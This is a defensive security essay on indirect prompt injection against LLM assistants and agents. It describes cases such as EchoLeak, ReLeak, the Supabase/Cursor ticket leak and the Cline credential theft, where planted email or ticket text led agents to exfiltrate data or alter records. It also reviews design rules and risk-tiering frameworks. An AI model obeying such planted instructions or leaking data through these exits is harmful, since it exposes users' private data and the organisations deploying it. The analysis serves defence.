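*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that used an email written to look like ordinary business correspondence. The email did nothing until the victim asked Copilot a question about internal work. Copilot then retrieved the email along with the internal material and followed the email's instructions. Its answer included an image whose address contained the stolen data, and the chat window sent the data out when it loaded the image. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim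 didn't have to click anything.

Microsoft had defences at several points on this path. A classifier checked incoming text for injections, a filter removed outside links from answers, and the browser would load images only from approved addresses. The attack got past all three. The image restriction failed because one of the approved addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from other addresses. The safety of a list of approved destinations therefore depends on what each destination will do with a request.

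Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral also report that Microsoft began removing some links and images from outside content, and reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside emails in certain contexts. EchoLeak was demonstrated on a live product, but neither Microsoft nor the researchers knew of any customer who had lost data.

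The case is awkward for organisations that buy AI products rather than build them. Aim Labs (2025), Aim Security's research group, wrote that to its knowledge no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. A buyer could still have reduced the loss by restricting which files each employee, and therefore Copilot, could open.

### A database connector and a code repository

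*The Lethal Trifecta*, a wiki entry in the AI Agent Knowledge Base, describes two other cases that began with text anyone could submit through a public form.

One demonstration used Supabase, a database service, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A connector let the agent query the database with a service key, which bypasses the rules on which rows each user may read. An attacker submitted a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When the agent processed the ticket, it read a private table of access tokens and wrote the tokens into the ticket, where the attacker could see them.

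The attack came in and the data went out through the same ticket. Customer service commonly uses one channel for both directions because support staff answer people where they write. The agent's key allowed everything it did, so it broke no database rule and there was no permission flaw to patch. The fix was up to whoever set up the connection. The wiki recommends read-only access and avoiding keys with such broad permissions.

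The other case, from 2026, ended in a real compromise. Cline, an AI coding tool, used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. An attacker put instructions for the agent in the title of a report. Because the agent could run commands, the attacker was able to get beyond the sorting job and steal the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. Someone then released a malicious version of the package. Fixing the agent afterwards would not have been enough, because stolen credentials work until someone cancels them.

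The drawing would have revealed a route from sorting bug reports to the company's publishing keys, even though the job sounds low-risk.

### The same way in, with new exits

In June 2026, Varonis described SearchLeak, another way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. It chained three flaws, needed one click from the victim, and could expose emails, security codes and confidential files. Microsoft has fixed it. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports that Varonis called it critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. For EchoLeak, Microsoft's score was higher than the database's, at 9.3 against 7.5. A severity score is therefore a weak guide to what a particular organisation stands to lose, which depends on the data its own Copilot can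 reach.

On December 3, 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed three more attacks, together called ReLeak. The attacker sends an email that the victim never has to open. When the victim next makes a relevant request, Copilot retrieves the email and follows its instructions. The attacks differ only in how the data leaves. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the three routes as an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from that code, but the block failed. A reviewer should test a route that the vendor says is blocked before removing it from the drawing.

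Microsoft patched the three exits between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knows of no real attacks. The same team had found EchoLeak the year before. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made". The complaint is fair about exits, because each patch closes one but the email still gets in and the data is still within reach. The next researcher only has to find another exit.

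### What would have stopped each case

For each case, the table gives one change that would have blocked the path the researchers or attackers used. These are judgements made with hindsight, and a determined attacker might have found another path.

| Case | Data within reach | Way in | Exit | Known result | One change that would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | The user's emails and files | Email | Image that loads automatically | Demonstration | Exit: show answers without links or outside images |
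| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research (2025) | The user's inbox | Email | Web request from the provider's servers | Demonstration | Exit: no web access while the agent can read the inbox |
| Supabase with Cursor (2025) | The whole database, including access tokens | Support ticket | Reply written into the ticket | Demonstration | Access: a login that can't read the table of tokens |
| Cline (2026) | Publishing credentials | Title of a bug report | Commands the agent could run | Real theft, then a malicious release | Access: keep the credentials away from the job that reads reports |
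| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2026) | The user's emails, chats and files | Unread email | Image, file link or code | Demonstration | Input: keep outsiders' emails out of answers that draw on internal data |

The access changes would have had almost no effect on the systems' intended work. The Supabase agent didn't need access tokens to handle a ticket, and a program that labels bug reports doesn't need publishing keys. Copilot is harder to fix because people buy it to read their emails and files together. Keeping outsiders' emails out of those answers would have stopped both EchoLeak and ReLeak, but Copilot could no longer compare a supplier's latest offer with the contract on file. An organisation might reasonably apply that restriction only to staff who handle its most sensitive documents.

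### What criminals are doing

Four of the five cases in the table are demonstrations. To judge how much criminals use indirect injection, it helps to separate planted instructions found in the wild, instructions that an AI system obeyed, and data that an attacker received. There is plenty of evidence of planted instructions, but much less of the other two.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site owners had placed roughly 80% of these injections on their own sites. Two further data sources brought the total to 15,300 injections, many of them meant to protect content from AI systems, detect bots or improve a site's reputation. Only 220 came from users' comments and posts, which a stranger could leave on someone else's site. In the researchers' tests on 13 models, at most 8% of attempts worked.

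Google reached a similar view in April 2026 after scanning an archive of the public web. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results and a few injections aimed at stealing data, which were mostly crude experiments. But the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) describes the findings of Google and the security company Forcepoint as attacks "executed against production AI systems". Google was more cautious, since it counted instructions on web pages and didn't observe AI systems obeying them.

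More worryingly, *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, reports live websites with instructions meant to leak sensitive information, make unauthorised payments or get a scam advertisement past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of the advertisement trick working on a deployed system. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that in July, Zscaler researchers found sites trying to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect injection, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). State-aligned hackers have used injections too, though the case described in The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) was meant to interfere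 with AI tools that analyse malware.

The most relevant finding for a support mailbox came in October 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, an email security company, found phishing emails meant to manipulate both human readers and, through hidden instructions, AI assistants. The web scans by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues didn't cover email, so they couldn't have found these. Both scans also started by searching for known phrases, so they would probably miss an injection written like a routine business message, as EchoLeak's was.

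Criminals are trying indirect injection, and at least one attack, on Cline, ended in theft. Few other thefts are publicly known, but an attack like ShadowLeak could leave no trace on the victim's network, so the true number may be higher. An organisation shouldn't leave a path open because there are few known victims, especially when the path is easy to close.

### The support assistant's paths

The retailer's shortest path is the fake delivery complaint that gets other customers' details sent back in the reply. This attack takes much less ingenuity than EchoLeak. The data leaves in the product's normal output, so defenders have no hidden channel to find and close.

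The full drawing shows two ways for an attacker to get text to the model. One is the incoming email, including any text the software extracts from attachments. The other is the customer record, because customers write their own delivery notes and the model reads them when it looks up an order. The model can read three sources besides the help articles meant for customers: the customer records, the staff-only articles and the system prompt. Data can leave in the reply to the sender, in a message to another address if the sending tool accepts one, or through an image that loads when the recipient opens the reply. That makes up to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 paths. Removing the 600 staff articles from the index would cut the maximum to 12.

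An attacker may need the image exit because the person who sends an injection isn't always its author. Customers often forward a suspicious message to a company and ask whether it's genuine. If that message is one of the phishing emails that Barracuda found, the customer unknowingly passes the attacker's instructions to the assistant. The reply goes to the customer, so the attacker needs another way to get the data out, such as an image. Delivery notes create a similar path. If the assistant searches for a common name and gets several records, a note in one could affect a reply about another.

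Letting the assistant discuss only the account that matches the sender's email address would help, but the address doesn't prove who is asking. The sender's software fills in the "From" line of an email, so a sender can put someone else's address there. Mail servers can catch many forgeries by checking whether a message came from a server that the address's domain has approved, but a message from a stolen mailbox would still pass.

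An attacker who knows a customer's email address can forge it in the "From" line of an email and put their own address in the separate "Reply-To" field. If the retailer's software looks up the customer by the first address and replies to the second, the attacker can ask where the parcel is going, and the answer will go to them instead of the customer. This involves no prompt injection, so a filter for planted instructions would not catch it. The drawing should therefore record which address the software uses to look up the customer and which one it replies to.

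## Applying rules about dangerous combinations

Tracing every path through an application takes time, and the resulting diagram goes out of date whenever someone adds a connector. Two published rules are quicker to apply. Each names three capabilities that an LLM application shouldn't combine without supervision, so a reviewer needs little more than a list of what the application reads and what its tools do.

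### The lethal trifecta

The lethal trifecta, which Willison named in June 2025, is the combination of:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data

Removing any one of the three prevents data theft, as in the path drawing. Willison advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. He doesn't trust products that claim to catch 95% of injections, because that rate is unacceptable in web security.

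He worries most about people who mix tools from different suppliers. When a vendor's own product leaks data, the vendor can usually block the route the data took, but nobody is responsible for a combination that a user put together. Sometimes a single connector creates the dangerous combination. GitHub's official connector could read bug reports written by strangers, open private code repositories and publish proposed changes where the strangers could see them.

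*PIPE* (Thacker, 2023), a primer on prompt injection, has an earlier and simpler version of this idea. It tells engineers to look for untrusted input and "impactful functionality", meaning anything important the model can do. The trifecta is narrower because it covers only data theft.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the check again. Unless someone supervises it, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

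- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a database record, a file or a bank payment. An agent that needs all three properties can run only if a person approves what it does or the developer finds "another reliable means of validation".

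Any application with the lethal trifecta also has all three of Meta's properties, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose an accounts assistant reads suppliers' emails and can update their bank details, but can't send anything out. An attacker couldn't steal data through it, so it passes Willison's test, but it fails Meta's because they could still redirect a supplier's next payment to their own account.

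### What Meta's examples give up

Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents. One is an email assistant that reads new messages, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email could tell it to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Meta gives three ways to prevent this, and one solution for each of three other agents:

| Agent | What it gives up | Control |
|---|---|---|
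| Email assistant | Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends |
| Email assistant | Sensitive access | It runs in a setting with no real data, such as a test environment |
| Email assistant | Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft |
| Travel assistant | Free action and communication | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent can't open web addresses it has made up |
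| Web research assistant | Sensitive access | Its browser is isolated and has none of the user's logins |
| Coding agent on internal systems | Untrustworthy input | Software filters everything it reads by who wrote it, and people review items blocked by mistake |

In most of these agents, controls limit a property without removing it. The travel assistant still makes web requests and spends money, so whether it satisfies the rule depends on how well its controls work. Two products with similar controls leaked data in 2026.

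Anthropic's assistant Claude had a restriction much like the travel assistant's. Its web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how Ayush Paul got around this by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and telling Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out their name. Claude never made up an address, but the sequence of pages it requested revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

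In the other case, the recipient was trusted. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval, but the emails could contain external images that leaked data when the user opened the message. A reviewer should therefore treat an agent's ability to communicate as removed only if the control covers every exit on the path drawing.

### Sessions and one-way switches

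Meta's limit applies within a session, which ends when the agent restarts with a fresh context window. The context window is all the text the model is processing. If the retailer's assistant starts each email with an empty context window, an instruction in Monday's complaint can't affect Tuesday's reply. But saved notes can carry the instruction over, so a session that reads them isn't really fresh.

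An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with access to the internet but not to internal systems. Software then disables its communication and gives it access to the internal systems. The agent may have picked up a prompt injection on the web, but it can no longer send out any private data it reads. Since Meta's third property includes changing state, the software should also block changes to the internal systems, or the injection could make the agent alter records there.

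The switch has to be one-way. If communication were turned back on, the context window would hold both the attacker's instructions and the private data, and the system could send that data out. Starting with the internal systems and browsing the web afterwards fails for the same reason. Ordinary software has to make the switch, because an injection could cause a model to undo it.

### Harm without private data

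Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, liked the rule but objected to that label, because an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do damage even without access to private data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without that property can freely write to and communicate with other systems, but only those that don't matter to its user's security, as in a sealed test environment. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk".

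The reply successfully defends the rule, but applying the rule then depends mostly on what counts as "sensitive". For example, the retailer might have an agent that reads product reviews and posts public answers. It has no private data, so a hurried reviewer would count only two properties. An attacker could still make it announce a fake recall. On Ayzenberg's reading, the company's public account is probably a sensitive system, so the agent would need supervision. A reviewer has to ask what would happen if an attacker controlled each tool, which is close to Thacker's question about impactful functionality.

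The rule doesn't cover every harm, however the reviewer reads it. Meta excludes an agent's own mistakes and the lesser results of injection, such as misinformation in an answer. The delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers found it would swear on command. Neither rule aims to prevent that kind of embarrassment.

### One address counts like a medical archive

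Under both rules, a system either has access to private data or it doesn't, so an assistant that can see one delivery address counts the same as one that can search a hospital's archive.

Limiting each request to the record of the customer who wrote in would cut the number of records the retailer's assistant can reach from 200,000 to 1. The result under both rules would stay the same, because the assistant would still have all three properties. A team whose system fails either way may see little reason to make the change.

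Conversely, an agent with only two of the properties satisfies the rule even if its login opens every database in the company, in which case a single failed control would expose them all. Meta partly addresses this by calling the rule a supplement to least privilege, the practice of giving a system only the access its task needs. The retailer can therefore use the rule to decide whether to supervise the assistant, but the inventory is still the better guide to how much the retailer could lose.

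### A trusted sender can carry an attacker's text

Reading mail only from trusted senders is the weakest control in Meta's examples because it checks who sent a message but not whether its content is safe. A friend can forward a malicious email or have their mailbox hacked, and so can the retailer's customers.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested something close to this in a simulated accounts department. An email agent read suppliers' messages and passed what it found to an invoice agent, which reported to a coordinator that could change suppliers' bank details. A malicious email came from a supplier's usual address and carried a genuine invoice matching a real order. It also contained a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's account.

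The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed the account. In one run it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers. No money went to the wrong account, because the agents had approved the invoices before the change, but the next payment would have gone to the new account. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, so a current model might follow the note less often.

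Every agent in the department satisfied the Rule of Two on its own. The email agent had no private data and couldn't change anything, and the coordinator never read email. Alhindi therefore checks the whole team. Let *R(U)* be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and *R(P)* the set that private data can reach. Let *F(a)* be the functions that agent *a* can call. The team breaks the rule if

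there is an agent *a* in *R(U)* ∩ *R(P)* such that *F(a)* includes a function that changes state or sends something out

Four of the five agents met this condition. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small program that had no language model. It copied the invoice number, order number, total and supplier and discarded the rest. In 40 more runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed.

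That remedy works when the task needs only a few fixed fields, but a customer's complaint has to reach the model as the customer wrote it. In that case, Alhindi suggests removing private data or the ability to act from every agent the text can reach, or cutting the links that carry the text to those agents. If the retailer lets its assistant pass refund questions to a finance agent, it should apply the rule to the two agents together.

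### Approval without reading

The rule allows an agent to have all three properties if it is supervised, but the protection depends largely on what the supervisor does. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning. It also says that human approval doesn't suit agents that run in the background, and it is researching whether other AI systems could do the checking.

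In the Hacker News discussion *New prompt injection papers*, a commenter argued that much of the value of language models depends on having all three properties. A reviewer with too many requests would approve everything, which would be the same as having no reviewer. A study by Anthropic gives this some support, since only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The agent may also choose what the reviewer sees. For example, a support agent that asks permission to send a refund typically also writes the case summary, which an injection can influence.

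Still, a reviewer comparing one draft with one customer's record can spot an address that belongs to someone else. Under the rule, that reviewer's approval counts the same as approval from someone who clicks through 300 warnings a day, so the retailer needs to decide what approval involves before relying on it.

### Whether better models make the rules unnecessary

Meta presented its rule as a stopgap until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. In August 2026 Anthropic suggested that its coding tool, Claude Code, had nearly reached that point. It made "auto mode", which removes most requests for the user's approval, the default on most plans. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester that Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts using 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. One Anthropic employee wrote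 that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He described an attack that he thought auto mode might miss, in which each step looks like normal programming. A software package includes instructions for the agent to download test files using a second package, and the second package steals the data.

The result is impressive, and it weakens the case for applying the rule mechanically to those models in that product. It is much weaker evidence about a support assistant that has different tools, perhaps runs on a cheaper model, and answers anyone who emails it. The retailer would need its own tests, and if those were wrong, only the limits on what data the assistant can access and how it can send data out would protect the customer records from an attacker.

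### How many agents have all three properties

The widely repeated figure that 98% of AI agents have the lethal trifecta comes from *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), which assessed 100 commercial and publicly available agents in ten classes. Every agent in eight of the classes had the combination, as did all but one in each of the other two.

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) attributes the work to independent researchers. All three lead authors list an affiliation with Adversa AI, a security company, though contributors came from other organisations, including Cisco and NIST. The work was a desk assessment, although SecurityWeek wrote that the agents had been "tested". According to Adversa AI's published method, the scores describe each agent's documented default settings, and any default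 channel for sending data outside the operator's control counts as external communication. An agent that can load an image probably qualifies under such a broad definition.

The paper describes that third capability inconsistently, as outbound action in one place and as the ability to execute tools in another. It also says that some conversational bots get low risk scores because they lack part of the trifecta, yet it counts every agent in the conversational class as having all of it. The sample consists of well-known products that businesses buy, so it can't represent the simpler applications that companies build for themselves.

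*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined the individual tools offered by 1,360 servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. The researchers ran the suspicious tools to confirm what they could do. They found that 27% of servers had at least one tool that could take in outside text, read private data or send data out, but only two servers could do all three.

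The two findings are consistent if the combination mostly arises when servers are used together. Roughly 130 of the servers could take in outside text, 155 could read private data and 95 could send data out, which gives nearly two million ways to pick one of each. A company that approves tools one at a time could therefore approve three that are harmless separately but form the trifecta together.

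The 98% figure is good evidence that the combination is normal in commercial agents, but the exact number means little. An agent with all three properties still complies with Meta's rule if someone properly supervises it, so 98% isn't the share of agents that break the rule.

### The support assistant's choices

The retailer's assistant fails both rules. Anyone can email it, its account can read 200,000 customer records, and it sends replies without review. Willison considers outgoing communication by far the easiest of these three capabilities to restrict without making a system much less useful. That is true of a research assistant, which can work without most ways of sending data out. But a support assistant's job is to send replies, and the person who receives the reply may be the attacker.

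The retailer could remove the assistant's access to private data by disconnecting the customer database, removing the 600 staff articles and replacing the mailbox login, which can also open 60,000 past conversations. The assistant would then answer general questions from the 4,400 help articles suitable for customers, with no human review. An attacker could still get it to give a rude or false answer, but couldn't steal anyone else's details. However, the assistant couldn't tell customers where their parcels are.

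The retailer could remove the untrusted content from part of the work. Customers could log in to the website, select an order and choose a question from a menu, so that none of their words reached the model. The software would also have to leave out the delivery notes, which customers write. But with so little left to interpret, the retailer might not need a language model.

Another option is to have staff approve every reply and to block other ways for data to leave, such as images. At 1,000 emails a day and one minute each, approval would take about 17 hours of staff time daily. The assistant would then satisfy Meta's rule, but it could still access all 200,000 records.

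The retailer could also split the job between two sessions. The first would read the email without access to customer records and pick one of ten request types. Software would then look up the customer and start a second session, which would receive the record and the request type but not the email. An attacker could influence little beyond which type the first session picked. Customers with unusual problems would need help from a person.

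Finally, the assistant could keep all three properties in a much more limited form. Software would confirm who the customer is, give the model only that customer's record, and send a plain-text reply to the address on file. Under Meta's rule, the assistant would still need supervision unless an automatic check on each reply counted as reliable validation. But an attacker could steal at most one customer's details with one email, so this design is safer than relying on human approval for an assistant that can read every customer's record.

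Until the retailer builds that lookup, it could let the assistant answer general questions by itself and leave anything about an account to staff.

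## Assigning a risk tier

The retailer can use the combination rules to decide whether its assistant needs supervision, but not how thoroughly to check it before release. A company with fifty AI applications can't give every one a full security review, so many organisations sort them into risk tiers, which determine the controls and approvals each application needs before release. For example, a team manager might approve a tool in the bottom tier, while a tool in the top tier needs an outside audit.

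Three published methods can assign the same system very different risk tiers, mainly because they treat data access differently. One uses the highest of twelve scores, another multiplies four scores, and the third uses only how freely the system can act.

### Taking the highest of twelve scores

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, describe a method for agents that an organisation builds for itself. An assessor gives the agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions:

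| Dimension | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | A person can step in | No live oversight |
| Decision scope | One task | One department or function | Whole organisation |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Chained steps | Continuous loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or edits content | Carries out transactions |
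| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Other domains or other companies' systems |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | Whole organisation or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or effects that spread |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents |
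| Data sensitivity | Public or harmless | Internal or confidential | Regulated, or the company's most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Across sessions or by inference |
| Data egress paths | Constrained | Several, all controlled | Several tools or external routes |

"Blast radius" here means how many people a failure could affect, before any allowance for controls.

The assessor also chooses one of five autonomy levels. At level 1 the user directs every action, and at level 2 the user and the agent plan and act together. At level 3 the agent leads but consults the user. At level 4 the agent asks for approval only in specified risky situations, and at level 5 the user can only watch.

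The tier then follows from these rules:

- Tier 3 (high risk): any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is 5.
- Tier 2 (medium risk): the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- Tier 1 (low risk): every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

An autonomy level of 3 or 4 also raises a borderline system from Tier 1 to Tier 2. A system made of several agents takes the highest tier among its agents.

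Tier 1 calls for controls such as documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 calls for controls such as limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 can require third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the board may have to approve the release.

Liu and colleagues scored a typical agent of each of seven types to show how the method works:

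| Type of agent | Total | Average | Highest score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 28 | 2.33 | 3 | 3 |
| Tool-using agent | 25 | 2.08 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 23 | 1.92 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision support system | 17 | 1.42 | 3 | 3 |
| Transaction agent | 15 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | 14 | 1.17 | 2 | 2 |
| Coding assistant that only suggests code | 14 | 1.17 | 2 | 2 |

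The decision support system shows why the method uses the highest score. It scores 1 or 2 on eleven dimensions, but it scores 3 for data sensitivity because it may work with regulated medical or financial data, and that 3 puts it in the top tier.

Averaging the scores never changes the tier, although Liu and colleagues say it helps to separate low from medium risk. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already puts the system in Tier 2 or Tier 3. An assessor could therefore skip the averaging step.

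There are 531,441 possible sets of twelve scores. Only one, all 1s, can give Tier 1, while 4,095 give Tier 2 and the remaining 99% give Tier 3. Real systems aren't spread evenly across these combinations, but Tier 1 is still very hard to reach. A chatbot that remembers the start of a conversation scores 2 for persistence, so it is already in Tier 2.

### Multiplying four scores

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) covers products bought from vendors as well as a company's own systems. The Alliance, an industry association, asks what the worst outcome would be if the system made a mistake or someone misused it. The assessor answers with a formula:

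risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system. Autonomy is how far the system can act without approval, and permission is what it can read, change, run or pass on. Impact is the greatest plausible harm from one incident, including the amount and kind of data an attacker could take. Each factor scores 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), and multiplying the four scores gives a result between 1 and 81. A tool that suggests marketing text scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

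The published scale has errors. The text mentions a five-point scale, but the table of scores stops at 3. In the high-risk example, an agent that can change access policies on live systems scores 3, 2, 3 and 3. The paper and an earlier preview, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), both give the product as 48. It is actually 54, and no four whole-number scores from 1 to 3 multiply to 48.

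A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't specify which totals count as low, medium or high, so the assessor has to choose a tier from written descriptions. A low-risk failure is trivial or easy to reverse. A medium-risk failure could harm people or break rules, but the organisation could remedy the harm or breach. A high-risk failure could kill people, cause enormous financial losses or violate fundamental rights.

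The tier determines how much of the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix applies. The matrix lists more than 240 control objectives in 18 areas.

- **Low:** a core set that includes access control, basic data protection and simple tests of the output. The organisation may fast-track approval.
- **Medium:** most of the catalogue, including tests with hostile inputs, detailed logs and a plan for AI incidents. One example in the paper uses 150 controls.
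- **High:** every relevant control, with an independent audit at least once a year, continuous monitoring and a way for people to stop the system or take over.

### Sorting by freedom to act

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published in November 2025, has no numerical scores. Amazon's cloud business sorts systems by agency, meaning what the system is allowed to do, and autonomy, meaning how far it can act without a person. It illustrates the four classes, called scopes, with an agent that arranges meetings:

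| Scope | What the agent may do | Meeting example | Some of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no agency | Read and recommend, in fixed steps that a person starts | Suggests free times | User and service logins, read-only access, fixed limits |
| 2: prescribed agency | Make changes that a person has approved | Sends the invitation once the user agrees | Identity checks on approvers, a record of every approval |
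| 3: supervised agency | Finish a task by itself after a person starts it | Books the best time without asking | A separate identity for the agent, full logs of its actions, isolated tools, a kill switch |
| 4: full agency | Start tasks by itself | Reads in meeting notes that six people agreed to meet, and books it | Continuous checks on identity and behaviour, automatic containment, a tamper-proof human override |

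The boundary between Scopes 2 and 3 is the hardest to place. AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI* puts a system in Scope 3 or higher if it can change anything without a person approving that specific action.

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a shorter page on the same method, recommends stronger protection for an agent's memory when the agent handles more sensitive data, but the data doesn't affect the agent's scope.

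### A read-only assistant with medical records

Suppose a hospital builds an assistant that searches patient records and answers doctors' questions, but can't change anything. In ARC, the regulated data scores 3, so the assistant goes into the top tier and may need outside validation and the board's approval. In Amazon's matrix, the same assistant belongs in Scope 1, the lowest.

AWS says risk in Scope 1 is limited because the system can't take direct action. That is reasonable for altered or deleted records, but not for leaks. In the EchoLeak demonstration, the data leaked through one of Copilot's ordinary answers. AWS lists prompt injection among the challenges for Scope 1, but mainly as something that could disrupt a fixed workflow.

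Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, objected to labelling read-only agents "no agency" because they still decide what to look up and how to combine it, so they can gather and reveal sensitive information. Huang proposed scoring what an agent does with data (1 for reading, 2 for writing, 3 for both) and multiplying that by a score from 1 to 3 for its independence. A result of 1 or 2 calls for standard controls, 3 or 4 for enhanced monitoring, 6 for leadership approval, and 9 for a comprehensive security programme.

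This is an improvement for agents that run unattended. One of Huang's example agents reads millions of payments a day to look for fraud, and it scores 1 × 3 = 3. The controls include an alert if a single session opens more than 50,000 customer records. But the hospital's assistant, which searches only when a doctor asks, would score 1 × 1 = 1, the lowest possible score. Huang tells organisations to consider how sensitive the data is, but leaves sensitivity out of the score.

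Sorting by consequences doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes four tiers, with healthcare in the highest and information retrieval in the lowest, but the hospital's assistant fits both descriptions.

Amazon's matrix is still useful for choosing controls on what an agent does, but a hospital that used it alone to decide how much review a system needs would give too little attention to patient records.

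### Maximum, average and product

Even when a method scores data access, combining that score with others can obscure it. The example below compares the hospital's assistant with an agent that reschedules a company's deliveries and scores medium on all four of CBRA's factors. The scores are judgements made for this comparison.

| | Criticality | Autonomy | Permission | Impact | Average | Product | Maximum |
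|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital assistant | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Delivery agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 2 |

Averaging the scores rates the hospital assistant and the delivery agent as equally risky. Multiplying them ranks the delivery agent higher, because the hospital assistant's low autonomy reduces its total. Only taking the maximum ranks the hospital assistant, which has the patient records, as riskier.

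Multiplication makes sense when one factor limits how much another can matter. An agent with wide permissions is less dangerous if a person checks everything it does. But low autonomy doesn't make a leaked medical history less harmful, and it may not make the leak less likely if the system can reveal the data in an ordinary answer. The formula also treats a high impact as exactly three times as bad as a low one, but the scores are only labels for low, medium and high, and nothing in the method justifies that ratio.

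The effect can be stronger in more elaborate formulas. *Recursive Governance* (2026) calculates risk as

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

where *I* is impact, up to 10, *A* is autonomy, up to 5, and *T* is a score for the agent's tools, capped at 20. The maximum is 38, and an agent needs at least 15.2 to reach the second-highest tier. The cap has a sensible purpose. It stops a harmless read-only agent with 60 tools from ranking near the top, and that agent gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2. But give the agent the worst possible impact, 10, and leave its autonomy at 1, and the result is still only 6 + 8 = 14. An agent with that autonomy score can't reach either of the top two tiers, whatever data it reads.

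One clear advantage of the product is that it falls whenever a score improves. Reducing permission from 3 to 2 cuts a CBRA total by a third, and the Alliance recommends using the formula to plan such reductions. A maximum doesn't fall until every 3 is gone, so a team could fix five of six serious problems and stay in the same tier. A company could therefore use the maximum to decide who must approve a release and the product to track progress. The Alliance also advises keeping all four scores, since two systems with the same total can have different problems.

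### Who can write to the model

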